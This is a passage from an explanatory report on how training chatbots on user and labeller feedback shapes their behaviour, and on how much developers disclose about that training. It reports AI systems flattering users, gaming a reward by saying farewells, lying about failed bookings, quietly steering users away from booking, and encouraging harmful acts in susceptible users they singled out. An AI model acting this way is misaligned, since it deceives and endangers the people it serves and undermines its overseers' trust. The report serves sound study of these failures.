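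A researcher could have people, an AI judge and the larger-model rule each pick a winner from the same pairs, then train a separate copy of the supervised model on each set of choices. Testing the three models for variety, calibration, persuasiveness and refusals would show which changes depend on human judgement. Melikidze and colleagues got good results from DPO with 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs. At $5 per comparison, 10,000 human choices would cost $50,000.

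## Evidence from chatbots trained on users' reactions

A company with millions of users can collect far more judgements from them than from paid labellers, at almost no cost. Users leave a thumbs-up, a heart or a complaint, and the company can train a reward model to predict these reactions. OpenAI and Meta have done this with chatbots in public use.

### How users' reactions differ from paid comparisons

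Labellers judge every pair of responses they receive, but users react only when they choose to. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people put a heart on about 0.1% of messages from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. The hearts clustered in areas such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so they provide little evidence of what people want from, say, tax advice.

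Users also judge answers immediately, so someone may like a chatbot's advice about a loan and regret following it a year later. They also seldom see a second answer to compare with the first. If a parent gives a thumbs-up to a charming account of the Moon landing, the developer learns that the parent liked it, but not whether they would have preferred a more accurate one. Without pairs of answers, the developer can't use the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so the reward model instead estimates the probability that an answer will get a particular reaction.

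These differences can distort the reward, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* with Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. A reward model trained on these reactions favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play, had a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, so the reward model could predict reactions from the topic rather than the answer.

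Some users give feedback in their next message, for example by complaining that the chatbot misunderstood them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on such feedback raised scores on one chat benchmark but not on a harder one. Unlike users, paid reviewers such as those on Project Lily have instructions to mark down flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time,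 according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't say what that signal was.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Suppose an honest correction originally scores 1 point higher than a flattering answer, and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the correction ahead by 0.4, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, which only a test of the combined model could reveal.

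The combined model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of prompts. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But because OpenAI had trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, good ratings were weak evidence that it had improved in other ways.

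OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The company promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, it had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

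### What OpenAI's account establishes

OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company changed, which tests it ran and why it went ahead, but weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. No one has published an experiment that retrains the model with one of the changes left out.

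Outsiders also can't tell how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it called them an additional signal in this update. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years.

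The explanation is plausible because optimising a reward that favours agreement makes a model agree more. But the incident alone can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward.

### Meta's experiments with real users

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of users' reactions in a different chatbot. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). The versions differed only in the weight on a third reward, which predicted whether a user would react with a heart. Each version answered at least a million prompts from Meta AI's users.

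| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 280 more per million messages. The model's behaviour changed more noticeably, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. It also learned to end conversations, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The version trained with the most weight on hearts answered a user who typed gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Response length barely changed, so the familiar bias towards longer answers doesn't explain these changes.

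The hearts reward also penalised some proper refusals, because users rarely like being refused. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions. Han and colleagues prefer the lower weight as a compromise.

The experiment is strong evidence that training on users' reactions can change a deployed chatbot's personality and teach it tricks. But it didn't test whether the chatbot agreed with more false claims, which is a reasonable worry because the hearts reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

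Nie and colleagues later decided against using predicted reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences, and used predicted reactions only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. Seven of the eight versions they released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased users' engagement in week-long A/B tests.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the reward, and afterwards tried to keep such win rates below 65%. They measured success by how many people used the characters and how much, which doesn't show whether the conversations were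 good for users.

### Manipulating simulated users

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to see whether it will encourage real people to take drugs, so *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Another copy of Llama, or GPT-4o-mini in one setting, played the users and rated the answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, without needing pairs of answers to compare.

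They built four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts in all, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in each:

- In therapy conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
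- On political questions, it strongly agreed with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, harmful answers could win over all the simulated users, which isn't realistic for therapy, so the researchers reduced the share of such users in that setting to as little as 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by background details in the prompt, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the prompt didn't call them gullible.

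Harm to so few people is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them, and they hardly affect an average over all users. The chatbot trained with that share of susceptible users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies had mixed results. Mixing in safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

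Because the researchers controlled the rest of the training, the simulation shows, as the GPT-4o incident can't, that feedback from users who reward harmful answers is enough to produce manipulation. Similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters suggest that the effect isn't limited to one small model.

The study by Williams and colleagues can't show how often this happens in real products. They chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. User feedback was also the chatbot's only reward in the main experiments, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined it with other rewards. The researchers argue that a small minority of real users probably give such feedback, which seems likely, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to pick out these people.

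### Optimising for public votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena see two answers side by side, so their votes resemble paid labellers' comparisons more than a thumbs-up does. But visitors still choose when to vote, usually judge quickly and have no labelling guide. Developers also have a commercial reason to please them, because the site ranks chatbots publicly.

The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group behind the site, added each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the calculation. A model's score then reflects only the wins that these features don't account for. Length had about eight times as much influence as any other feature. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjustment may overcorrect, since some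 answers are longer because they explain more.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues found in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, while the number of emojis had almost no effect of its own. These findings are also correlations, and better answers may happen to be more positive.

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, reproduced by Willison, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version ranked second, or fifth after the adjustment for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard version, which the public could download, later ranked 32nd. The site's operators, by then called LMArena, released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

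LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. The episode shows how far a version tuned to please voters can outrank the standard one, but it's unclear whether RLHF made the difference because Meta hasn't explained how it customised the model.

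A developer can also optimise for votes by testing many versions and publishing the winner, which is best-of-N applied to whole models. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

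Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. Several of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site. Two identical copies of a model scored 1069 and 1052, and two different versions of a larger one scored 1097 and 1059. Their simulations suggest much bigger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from twenty in another.

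In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also points out that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from such chance differences.

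When the versions really differ, some of the winner's gain will remain after new votes, because voters do prefer it. In a statement relayed by The Decoder, LMArena wrote that if testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This argument is convincing only to the extent that people vote for what serves them, and the studies of style suggest that they also vote for length and cheerfulness.

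The rules have since become stricter. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions privately, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

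### Tracing a habit to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a more thorough investigation of another unwanted habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that 66.7% of the mentions came from users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses. Per response, Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

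OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5's training had already started, and the model still tended to mention goblins.

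This is better evidence about a cause than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because it identifies a particular reward and shows which answers that reward favoured. It still isn't a full experiment, since OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the reward. The case shows how one reward can have unintended effects, but it isn't evidence that users wanted goblins, because the reward encouraged a chosen style and didn't come from users' reactions.

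Training can also make a behavior more common when the reward model scores text without it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, yet the average number per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying emojis from earlier in the conversations and that training had amplified this copying.

### Why lawsuits don't settle the cause

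Some lawsuits allege that chatbots harmed users, for example by encouraging delusions or failing to discourage suicide. Even if a court finds that a chatbot contributed to a death, it may not decide which part of the chatbot's training was responsible.

A transcript can show that a chatbot validated a user's delusion, but the reply could result from any stage of training, the system prompt or stored memories of the user. Software bugs can also change a product's behaviour. Anthropic traced a problem in its coding tool, Claude Code, to a bug that affected old sessions. To attribute a harmful reply to RLHF, investigators would need to compare the model before and after RLHF, as researchers do with open models. A case that made the necessary versions or the company's own test results public could provide much better evidence than the original complaint.

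## What the public is told about training, and why it draws less attention than chatbots

Anyone trying to trace a chatbot's behaviour to its training depends heavily on what the developer has published. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their disclosures for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of an index that began in 2023. The average score was 41.

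### What the index asks about labellers

Several of the index's questions, called indicators, concern the people who produce training data. To earn the point for labour practices, a developer must disclose workers' pay, name any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and describe their labour protections. Other indicators cover the main sources of human-made data and the instructions developers give those sources. Another covers a developer's reasons for using AI-generated data. Part of its sample answer describes RLHF, in which a model writes candidate answers and people choose between them.

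Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a report on each company. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3, and its *Anthropic Transparency Report* covers Claude 4.

| What the developer must disclose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of new human-made data | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions for producing it | 0 | 0 |
| Workers' pay, location and protections | 0 | 0 |
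| Purpose of AI-generated data | 0 | 0 |
| How users learn that their data is used in training | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI disclosed nothing on any of these points. Anthropic said that its own teams and outside vendors produce human data, but called further details proprietary. It has published wellbeing standards for crowd workers, but not how much they are paid. It had also described its labelling instructions in its early RLHF research, but Stanford CRFM gave no credit for this because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them.

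The scores are only a rough guide to what the public can find out. OpenAI has a help page about using conversations to improve its models, yet it scored zero for telling users about this because that entry in its report was blank. A developer can earn the labour point by stating that it doesn't know how its data workers are treated. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers how many comparisons a developer used, how often labellers agreed, what share of the judging was done by AI, or how much weight each reward had.

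### How the scores have changed

The average fell 17 points from its 2024 level of 58. The table shows some companies' totals and their 2025 scores in two areas. Data acquisition includes the labour indicators, and behaviour policy covers published rules for how a model should act.

| Company | Total, 2024 | Total, 2025 | Data acquisition | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
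| Writer | 56 | 72 | 58% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 25% | 100% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 33% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 8% | 75% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 33% | 75% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all companies scored | 58 | 41 | 31% | 67% |

(In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the average they report.)

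Companies changed less than the fall in the average suggests. The nine companies scored in both years lost only five or six points on average, so most of the drop comes from changes in which companies the index covered. The indicators also changed, with 55 of the 100 new in 2025 and only nine left unchanged.

Even so, some companies clearly disclosed less. In 2025, Meta lost the points it had previously earned for its instructions for creating data and for describing the stages and objectives of training. It published no technical report for Llama 4, so there is no update to its detailed accounts of how it collected comparisons for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

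Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers documented, partly because a company can disclose facts that outsiders could not find.

IBM earned every point for data, computing and training methods, which shows that a company can disclose far more. It also disclosed a budget of about $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. But Granite is a small model sold mainly to businesses, so IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

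### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Providers must follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The Commission has been able to enforce this rule since 2 August 2026.

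The duty covers post-training as well as pretraining, so it applies to comparisons bought from contractors. But the template has no separate section for them. It has sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, users' data, AI-generated data and everything else.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated four days before enforcement began, covers vendors' work in two sentences in that final section. According to these, OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks, and experienced professionals, for example, helped create data representing real office work. Readers can't tell whether these people wrote answers, compared them or did both. The section on AI-generated data lists GPT-5.4 as one source of training examples but doesn't specify whether models also judged answers.

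Developers use the template to report the total size of their training data, but this reveals little about RLHF, because the data used for RLHF can be a small share of the total and still have a large effect on how a chatbot answers. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If it had used 10 million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, they would make up at most 0.1% of that.

Many summaries are missing or vague. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tracker by a research group in Ireland, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one. It gives GPT-5.5 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A and an A+. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that its researchers found some summaries only by accident. It also criticizes phrases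 such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether a company did something. Most of the lab's criticism concerns web pages and copyright, so a good grade doesn't necessarily mean a developer has described its labelling well.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used to train generative AI systems offered to Californians. The law counts fine-tuning as training. Developers must describe the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, the types of label in any labelled dataset, and whether they bought or licensed the data. The law therefore seems to cover human comparisons too, but a developer could probably comply by stating that it had bought several million preference labels from vendors. It wouldn't have to publish the labellers' instructions or pay, or explain how it used their choices.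 Neither law requires a developer to release any comparisons.

### Published goals and how developers apply them

Companies publish much more about how they want their models to behave than about how they train them. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Both documents describe the behaviour the company wants and which considerations take priority when they conflict. Anthropic also uses its constitution directly in training, for example by having Claude rank possible answers against it.

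These documents help outsiders tell whether a company intended a chatbot's behaviour. If the chatbot refuses a harmless request, for instance, they can check whether the published rules call for a refusal. But the rules don't show how the company turned them into rewards, or whether the rewards worked.

For example, a published rule might require warm and honest replies without specifying whether a chatbot may claim to know how a grieving user feels. Project Lily's guide does specify this, but the public knows about the guide only through a leak.

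The order of priorities can also change between labelling the training data and evaluating the finished model, as it did for InstructGPT. Outsiders know this only because Ouyang and colleagues described both sets of instructions.

Meta changed a chatbot's behaviour just by giving more weight to predicted heart reactions in the reward, which it could have done without changing its stated goals. Similarly, OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

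To check how a company applies its goals, outsiders would need the current labelling instructions, a sample of labellers' judgements and a description of how the company combines its rewards. None of the leading developers publishes all three for its current models.

### What ChatGPT users had been told

Contractors on Project Lily read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, which raised the question of whether users knew that people might read their chats. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells them this. According to Constantin, the company didn't answer before publication and pointed to a help page afterwards. Google tells users in Gemini itself that human reviewers read some saved chats.

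OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 states that the company may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. For ordinary ChatGPT accounts, the setting that permits this is on by default. Consent to training is weak evidence that users expected human review, because a person can know that a company trains on conversations and still think that only software reads them.

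Cox writes that most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users probably don't realise that people may read their conversations. Someone who works with the prompts agreed. This is a plausible guess, but neither of them had surveyed users.

European law may have required clearer notice. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. The duty applies even if the recipient can't identify anyone. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore had to tell users that contractors would receive their prompts, even if the contractors couldn't work out who had written them. Removing usernames and personal details would protect users' privacy but wouldn't replace this notice.

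The case concerned an EU agency that passed people's comments to a consultancy. No court has applied the ruling to Project Lily, and any that did would also have to decide whether OpenAI's privacy policy and help pages were clear enough. Constantin notes that Italy's privacy regulator had earlier fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign that included television and radio.

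### How much attention training gets

The evidence that people pay more attention to chatbots than to RLHF is indirect, though the claim seems obvious. The available surveys mostly measure people's use of AI, their hopes and fears about it, and their views on copyright.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI on whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. More than half of the public respondents used chatbots.

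So people can have firm views about training, at least about the use of someone else's work. But the survey can't represent the general population, because Loakman and Lin recruited participants in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people exchange survey responses, and most participants lived in Europe. The question was also about data that companies copy, not comparisons they pay people to make.

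Loakman and Lin describe other surveys that are larger or more systematic but don't address RLHF any more directly. The Pew Research Center questioned more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 AI researchers in 2024, and found that the researchers were much more optimistic about AI's effects than the public. A study of Australians in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, found that most had an adequate working understanding of AI, even if they rated their own knowledge as poor.

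Researchers could ask a representative sample how they think a chatbot learns which answers people like. Asking "Did you know that paid workers compare ChatGPT's answers?" would give away the fact and invite people to say yes. An open question would miss people who have a rough idea but can't describe it. They could start with an open question, then offer several explanations, including false ones, and count how many people choose the right one.

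To count news articles about RLHF, researchers would have to read them rather than search for the term, because many describe this kind of training without naming it. A story about GPT-4o's flattery is about a product, for example, but it is also about RLHF if it explains that OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings.

Search figures could exaggerate the difference in attention. Many people search for "ChatGPT" only to open the website, so those searches don't measure curiosity. Someone worried about Project Lily might search for "who reads my ChatGPT chats" and never learn the name of the training method. A fair comparison would use searches about how chatbots behave and searches about how companies train them, rather than searches for "ChatGPT" and the name of the method.

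### Why training might get less attention

**Daily contact.** More than 900 million people use ChatGPT, while OpenAI's projects employ perhaps ten thousand contractors, or about one for every 90,000 users. Most people have therefore probably never met anyone who does this work. If people mainly notice what they use, they should become interested in training when it affects them personally. Coverage of Project Lily fits this prediction. Cox's headline was about humans reading "your ChatGPT chats", and other outlets also led with privacy rather than how ratings might change the model.

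The public's direct contact with chatbots only partly explains why they draw more attention than RLHF. People have no more contact with pretraining, yet it has drawn years of lawsuits and public argument. Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books. Authors and publishers could identify their own work and claim that a company had taken it. Labellers who compare model responses are usually paid for their choices and sign away any rights to them, so nobody has a similar claim to that data.

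If confidentiality were the main reason training draws little attention, both leaks and openly documented training should get coverage. The first prediction holds, since the leaked Project Lily documents led to articles in several countries, although hundreds of people had presumably known about the work already.

The second prediction has less support. OpenAI published its full labelling instructions for InstructGPT in 2022, and Anthropic described its workers' tasks the same year, but neither became nearly as well known as ChatGPT. The developers of Olmo and Apertus publish far more about training than the leading companies do, and few people outside the field have heard of either model. Those two models aren't a fair test, though, because few people use them. It would be a better test if OpenAI published the current labelling guide for ChatGPT.

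Well-known AI companies outsource labelling to vendors, and contracts often forbid the workers to talk about it. This probably keeps labelling out of the news until a reporter or union connects it with a famous product. Coverage of Google's raters and of the Kenyan workers on OpenAI's contract followed that pattern.

Yet outsourcing also helped make these stories newsworthy, because readers could compare a company's wealth with the low wages of the people working for it. Outsourcing may affect what the stories cover more than how much attention they get. They focus on pay, distress and insecure work, and rarely explain how a worker's choice between two answers affects a chatbot.

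**Technical difficulty.** Difficulty only partly explains why training draws less attention than chatbots, because the basic ideas are simple. Learning from people's choices is no harder to grasp than predicting the next word, and journalists had little trouble explaining that training on users' approval might produce a flatterer. The mathematics of reward models and KL penalties will never attract a large audience, and difficulty probably explains why coverage seldom goes further, for instance into why the policy might learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

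Training may draw less attention than chatbots partly because it rarely produces a visible event. A company can collect comparisons every day for years without giving reporters anything to cover, while a new chatbot has a launch date. If this matters, attention to training should jump after a failure. It did in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update and then gave an unusually detailed account of its rewards. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins also began with an odd habit that users could see. Legal deadlines can have the same effect on a smaller scale, as when the news site Euractiv covered the training summaries in the week that EU enforcement began.

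A chatbot's failures don't always draw public attention to its training, though. Much of the public discussion of GPT-4o was about whether a chatbot should flatter people or whether it had harmed them, and people can discuss those questions without mentioning a reward model.

Chatbots seem to draw more attention than training mostly because people use them every day, while training produces few events the public can see. People start with the product and become curious about its training when something goes wrong or affects them personally. Secrecy then limits how much they can learn. But these explanations overlap. Project Lily involved a leak, outsourced workers and users' own conversations, so it's impossible to tell from the coverage which of them mattered most.

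Low public interest may also reduce disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on transparency as those serving both businesses and consumers. They suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so ask how the developer built it, while ordinary users are less able to act on that information. If so, a company with hundreds of millions of users may feel little pressure to explain its labelling.

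### The arguments over disclosing more

The strongest reason for disclosure is that it allows outside scrutiny. If OpenAI published its current instructions and a sample of scores from Project Lily, researchers could check whether reviewers penalise flattery and whether changes to the instructions make scores inconsistent. Companies have reason to check this themselves, but the GPT-4o update shows that they can miss a problem that users notice within days.

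Disclosure would also help users make decisions. Someone who knew that a contractor might read a conversation could turn off data sharing or leave out a medical detail. Someone who knew that a chatbot had learned from users' approval might be more sceptical when it praised their business plan. Publishing labellers' pay and protections would also let them compare employers.

Companies reply that the details are valuable. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property as its reason for withholding information on 27 of the index's 100 indicators. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other information, could help competitors reconstruct its methods, and that revealing its data sources could help attackers plant harmful material in them.

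These arguments are stronger for some facts than for others. A competitor could learn a lot from a full set of reward weights, or save millions of dollars by training on another company's comparisons, but it would gain very little from knowing that labellers in two countries earn $20 an hour. Open Future (2024), a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, makes a similar point about training data in general, arguing that trade secrets shouldn't be a "blanket justification" for withholding it.

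Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, publicly describe how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues argue that a company can do this in general terms with little or no loss of security. Developers could probably describe their labelling in similarly general terms without giving away their methods.

Privacy is a better reason for withholding the comparisons themselves. Many begin with a real conversation, which may reveal who someone is even after software has removed names and addresses. Labellers could also be identified by their written comments. A company could still publish its instructions, its overall agreement rate and the share of judgements made by AI. It could also release comparisons based on prompts that paid writers invented for the purpose.

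Publishing criteria can also help contractors game them. A contractor who knows exactly what checkers look for can write comments that pass without reading the answers carefully. Publishing the instructions would add little to this risk because labellers already have them, but the details of quality checks are more sensitive.

Companies can game disclosure rules as well. The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of ticking boxes to avoid their real obligations under the EU rules. In the Transparency Index, almost all of IBM's entries follow the format of the researchers' sample answers. This makes the entries easy to compare and doesn't mean they are untrue, but it shows how closely a company can fit its disclosures to a scoring system. A company that wanted only a high score would have no reason to reveal a problem that the index didn't cover.

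*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) suggests deciding first who will use the information and what decisions it might inform. (Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.) For RLHF, this would mean different disclosures for different people. Users need a plain sentence in the chatbot saying that people may read conversations, with a link to the setting. Labellers need to know about pay, protections and the kind of material involved. Researchers need instructions and data they can test, and auditors could examine real comparisons and reward weights in confidence.

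A developer could tell the public a good deal, at little commercial risk, by publishing roughly how many comparisons it used for its latest model, what share came from people, users and AI, which countries the labellers worked in, and how often they agreed with each other. It could also state whether a programme such as Project Lily trains a reward model or only tests finished chatbots, which is unclear from the leaks.
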